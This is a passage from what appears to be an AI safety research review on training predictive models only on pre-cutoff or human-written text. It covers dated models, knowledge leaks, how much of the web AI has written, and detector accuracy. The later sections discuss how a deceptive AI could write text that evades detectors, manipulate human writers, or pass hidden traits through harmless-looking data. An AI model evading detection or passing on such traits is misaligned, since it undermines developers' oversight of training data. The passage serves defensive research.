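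Hubinger and colleagues expected the loss of data to make such models much less competitive. To reduce the loss, they suggested building datasets early that would still be large and rich enough to train models far in the future. A developer could also train on everything and ask only about the past, but they considered this fairly dangerous. For example, text up to 2022 shows that no nuclear war happened in 2020. If a model trained on that text were given news reports of such a war, it might continue as if the war had happened, treat the reports as fiction, or predict that a superintelligence had manipulated the past.

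A past-only model might also take its own existence into account. If it can tell that somebody built it, it may predict only histories in which somebody builds it. That would make prompts describing a slowdown in AI less effective. Given a prompt in which a disaster destroyed the chip factories in 2020, the model would still predict that some laboratory trained a large language model a few years later. Hubinger and colleagues raised this only as a possibility.

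### Models with a cutoff date

Economists have a separate reason to want past-only models. A model trained on text written after a stock market crash may appear to forecast the crash when it is only remembering it. To avoid this, He, Lv and colleagues trained models only on text available at each point in time (*Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, 2025). In *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025), they added versions that follow instructions.

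Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DatedGPT*, trained twelve small models with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. They sorted web pages by the date a crawler saved them. A page saved in 2015 may have been written in the 1990s but not in 2016, so this method keeps out later text even when it gets a page's age wrong. They then measured how well each model predicted text about different years and found that the trend clearly reversed at the model's cutoff.

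Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, used ten times as much text. They trained a model on it in date order and saved a copy after each year's text, a method Hubinger and colleagues had suggested for teaching models to predict the future. The 2024 copy scored 72% on a test of everyday reasoning, close to the 76% of Gemma-3-4B, an ordinary model of about the same size.

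Other groups chose cutoff dates before digital computers existed. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes Talkie, a model trained on English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and case law. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a model trained on text from 1700 to 1913, nearly all from books in Harvard's library. The table gives each model's score before any tuning on the same set of easy school science questions.

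| Model | Cutoff | Text collected, in tokens | Parameters | Science questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 54 billion | 7.2 billion | 43% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 260 billion | 13 billion | 56% |
| DatedGPT, latest version | 2024 | about 100 billion | 1.3 billion | 52% |
| Model by Kelly and colleagues, latest version | 2024 | 1 trillion | 4 billion | 54% |

Gemma-3-4B scored 82%. The scores come from different research groups but seem roughly comparable, because an older model, GPT-2 XL, scored about 51% in two of the groups' tests.

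The supply of text limits the historical models most. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes models trained on 3.1 billion words of Polish from before 1918, cites a rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per parameter. Talkie has exactly that ratio, and TypewriterLM reached about the same ratio by training on its text 2.6 times. Levine and colleagues estimate that they can collect well over a trillion tokens, which they think would be enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. By the same rule, a trillion tokens would support about 50 billion parameters. Beyond that, historical English text will start to run out.

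A modern model can answer questions about the past much better than one trained only on old text. In *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent earlier periods, the tuned version of Talkie scored 22.6 on knowledge questions, while Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98.2. Levine and colleagues gave their models a few example programs in Python, which was invented decades after the models' training cutoff, and 100 attempts at each new task. The only correct programs were single lines or small changes to the examples.

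A model trained only on text from before computers existed would probably give almost no weight to a hidden superintelligence, but it could not produce anything useful about AI safety either. Cutoffs in the years shortly before ChatGPT are more promising for safety work. Web archives already supply dated text for these cutoffs, and the yearly models show that the method works, though so far only at a small scale.

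### What leaks past the cutoff

Old documents are harder to date than web pages. A 7-billion-parameter version of Talkie could name the US president in 1936 and list his laws. The larger version can give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such facts can enter the training data through wrong catalogue dates, or through introductions and footnotes that later editors added.

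Luo and colleagues tested for leaks by asking several historical models about events from 1700 to 2025, with a modern model as the judge. The version of TypewriterLM with the highest strict score gave the right year and correct details for 6.2% of the events before its cutoff and for one of the 1,168 events after it (0.1%). The tuned Talkie did so for 34.5% of the events before its cutoff and none of the 1,025 after it, even though its makers knew it had learned about the postwar world. A low score on events after the cutoff therefore doesn't prove that a model is free of leaks, particularly when the model can recall little of what it was meant to learn.

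The researchers traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, one about the founding of Czechoslovakia and one about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to journals and collections. The library's catalogue sometimes lists a volume under the year its series began, so volumes printed decades later can pass a filter for 1913.

A leak about modern AI or the model's own origin would matter more than a stray fact about 1964, which hardly changes the probability of a hidden superintelligence. Luo and colleagues mention an earlier model, trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, that produced the phrase "Digitized by Google". A capable model could learn from such a phrase that somebody with computers had collected its training text long after the cutoff, which would help it infer that it exists after the cutoff too. Prompts can contain the same kind of clue, such as a Python program given to a model with a 1930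 cutoff.

### How much of the web AI has written

Removing AI-written text would let a developer train on recent data. The method relies on the model learning how its data were collected as well as what they describe. If no AI-written text gets through, the model might learn that AIs exist but that their writing never appears in its data. Asked to continue an extraordinary document, it would then predict what a human author would write. Articles by people about AI would stay in the data, whereas Tice and colleagues removed discussion of AI.

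Training only on human-written text now requires removing a lot of web text. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that 24% of web pages in August 2026 contained text that an AI had written or edited. The share was near zero before 2022, and since early 2025 it has risen by about 8 percentage points a year. They sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that supplies much of the text used to train language models.

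The researchers ran one detector on every page and a second on pages containing English, then corrected for the detectors' mistakes. They used texts of known origin to estimate how much AI writing the detectors missed. They estimated false alarms from pages saved before 2022, on which nearly every alarm should be false.

Their estimate covers every page in the archive, including pages that people wrote years ago, so it doesn't measure the share of new text. For new text, they cite an audit of 186,000 American newspaper articles from summer 2025, which found AI text in about 9%, and a study by the firm Graphite, which found that the AI share of newly published English articles rose sharply at first and then stayed roughly level from early 2025 to early 2026. Even while that share is level, the AI share of the whole archive can keep rising as new pages accumulate.

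AI text is also spread unevenly across the web. It appears on an estimated 33% of English-only pages and 17% of pages with no English. The share is about 30% on .com sites but about 6% on .edu and .gov sites. A developer could start with the parts of the web with less AI text, but would lose the variety of the rest.

### What a filter would miss

The detector that Visokay and colleagues ran on every page caught about 72% of fully AI-written English texts on one benchmark and 36% of those in other languages. It also wrongly flagged 4.5% of the English-only pages from before 2022. If a developer used it to filter English pages, 33% of which contain AI text, about one in eight of the remaining pages would contain AI text.

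Better detectors exist. Pangram 4, a commercial one, flagged only 2 of 20,100 pages from before 2022 and caught 71% of the non-English AI texts. Desai and colleagues found that the leading language models are also very good at recognising AI writing. But an average crawl contains about 1.6 billion pages with enough text to judge, and Visokay and colleagues could afford to run Pangram 4 on only a small sample.

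Hubinger and colleagues warned that if any AI text gets through, the rule "never predict AI text" no longer fits the data. But a model could still learn that AI text is rare, which would help. If a share s of a deceptive AI's documents passes the filter and all human documents pass, the risk falls as much as if the AI could match the user's condition only with probability s. With a baseline of 1% and a document that people would produce one time in 1,000, the risk depends on the filter as follows:

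| Share of the AI's documents that pass the filter | Chance that the AI wrote the document |
|---|---|
| 100% (no filter) | 91% |
| 28% | 74% |
| 1% | 9% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% |

A filter that misses 1% of AI-written documents has the same effect as lowering their baseline rate from 1% to 0.01%, but only if the model learns how the filter works and applies this to documents it has never seen. Hubinger and colleagues thought this would be hard to control, because nobody understands exactly how models generalise about the way their data were collected.

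The table also assumes that the filter works as well on a deceptive AI's writing as on ordinary AI writing, which is doubtful. The detectors were trained or tested on text whose authors mostly weren't trying to avoid detection. An AI that wanted its words to reach the readers of a predictive model would have a reason to write text that detectors miss. For such an AI, s could be close to 100% even if the filter removed nearly all the other AI text on the web.

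A malign superintelligence could manipulate people into writing what it wants, which Hubinger and colleagues considered perhaps a fatal flaw in training only on human-written text. Detectors can recognise some kinds of mixed authorship. When tested on essays and scientific texts that people had written together with language models, the main detector flagged 94% and the second flagged only 34%. But if somebody explains a false belief they got from an AI in their own words, the wording may contain no sign of where the belief came from.

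Past-only training largely avoids this problem, because no capable AI existed to influence the writers. A cutoff at the end of 2021 would also exclude almost all AI-written text without the need for a detector, although earlier models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3 had already produced some. The web collection that Kelly and colleagues used has 15 trillion tokens of English saved between 2013 and 2025. If a third of it predates 2022, the rule of 20 tokens per parameter would allow a model with about 250 billion parameters. Such a model would not know the alignment research of the past five years, and it would still have to guess what AIs had done since 2021 when asked about the present.

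### Traits that pass through harmless-looking data

Experiments on subliminal learning show that a model can pick up a trait from data that never mention it, so a filter that lets through AI text because it seems harmless could still let such traits through. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Cloud and colleagues (2025) told one model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then trained another model further on those sequences. The second model sometimes picked up the obsession, and answered a question about its favourite animal with a cat pun. The effect appeared reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and other experiments found it in smaller open models.

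LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the existing ones fixed. If the effect comes from LoRA, as the 2026 paper's title says, AI text in pretraining data may pass on much less of another AI's traits. The experiments also used data from a single model, while AI text on the web comes from many. The experiments are therefore only weak evidence that a small amount of AI text would give a newly pretrained model another AI's traits.

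Even projects that train only on past text have used modern AI in the tuning that follows. Levine and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to grade Talkie's answers, and trained Talkie further on its conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. After this tuning, a smaller version of Talkie wrote in the style of internet lists.

Yan and colleagues and Luo and colleagues took more care, limiting each answer in their tuning data to words from a source document of the right period, plus a short list of common words such as "the" and "this". This keeps out later facts. But in Yan and colleagues' case, a modern model still chose and arranged the words, and the results with number sequences suggest that a trait could pass through such choices. Luo and colleagues also tuned TypewriterLM with LoRA.

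Developers could avoid this by leaving the model untuned, since Hubinger and colleagues' proposals only need a model that continues documents. But an untuned model is harder to use. When asked about the historical events before its cutoff, Talkie gave fully correct answers 2.9% of the time before tuning and 34.5% afterwards.

Checking AI-written data for harmful content offers limited protection. Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, found that data could pass a safety screen and still make a small model misaligned. A developer who wants to exclude another AI's influence therefore needs to know who wrote a text as well as whether it looks safe. Even books from 1900 need this check if a modern AI transcribed them. Levine and colleagues found that modern AI systems read old pages more accurately than conventional software, but tend to insert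 modern facts.
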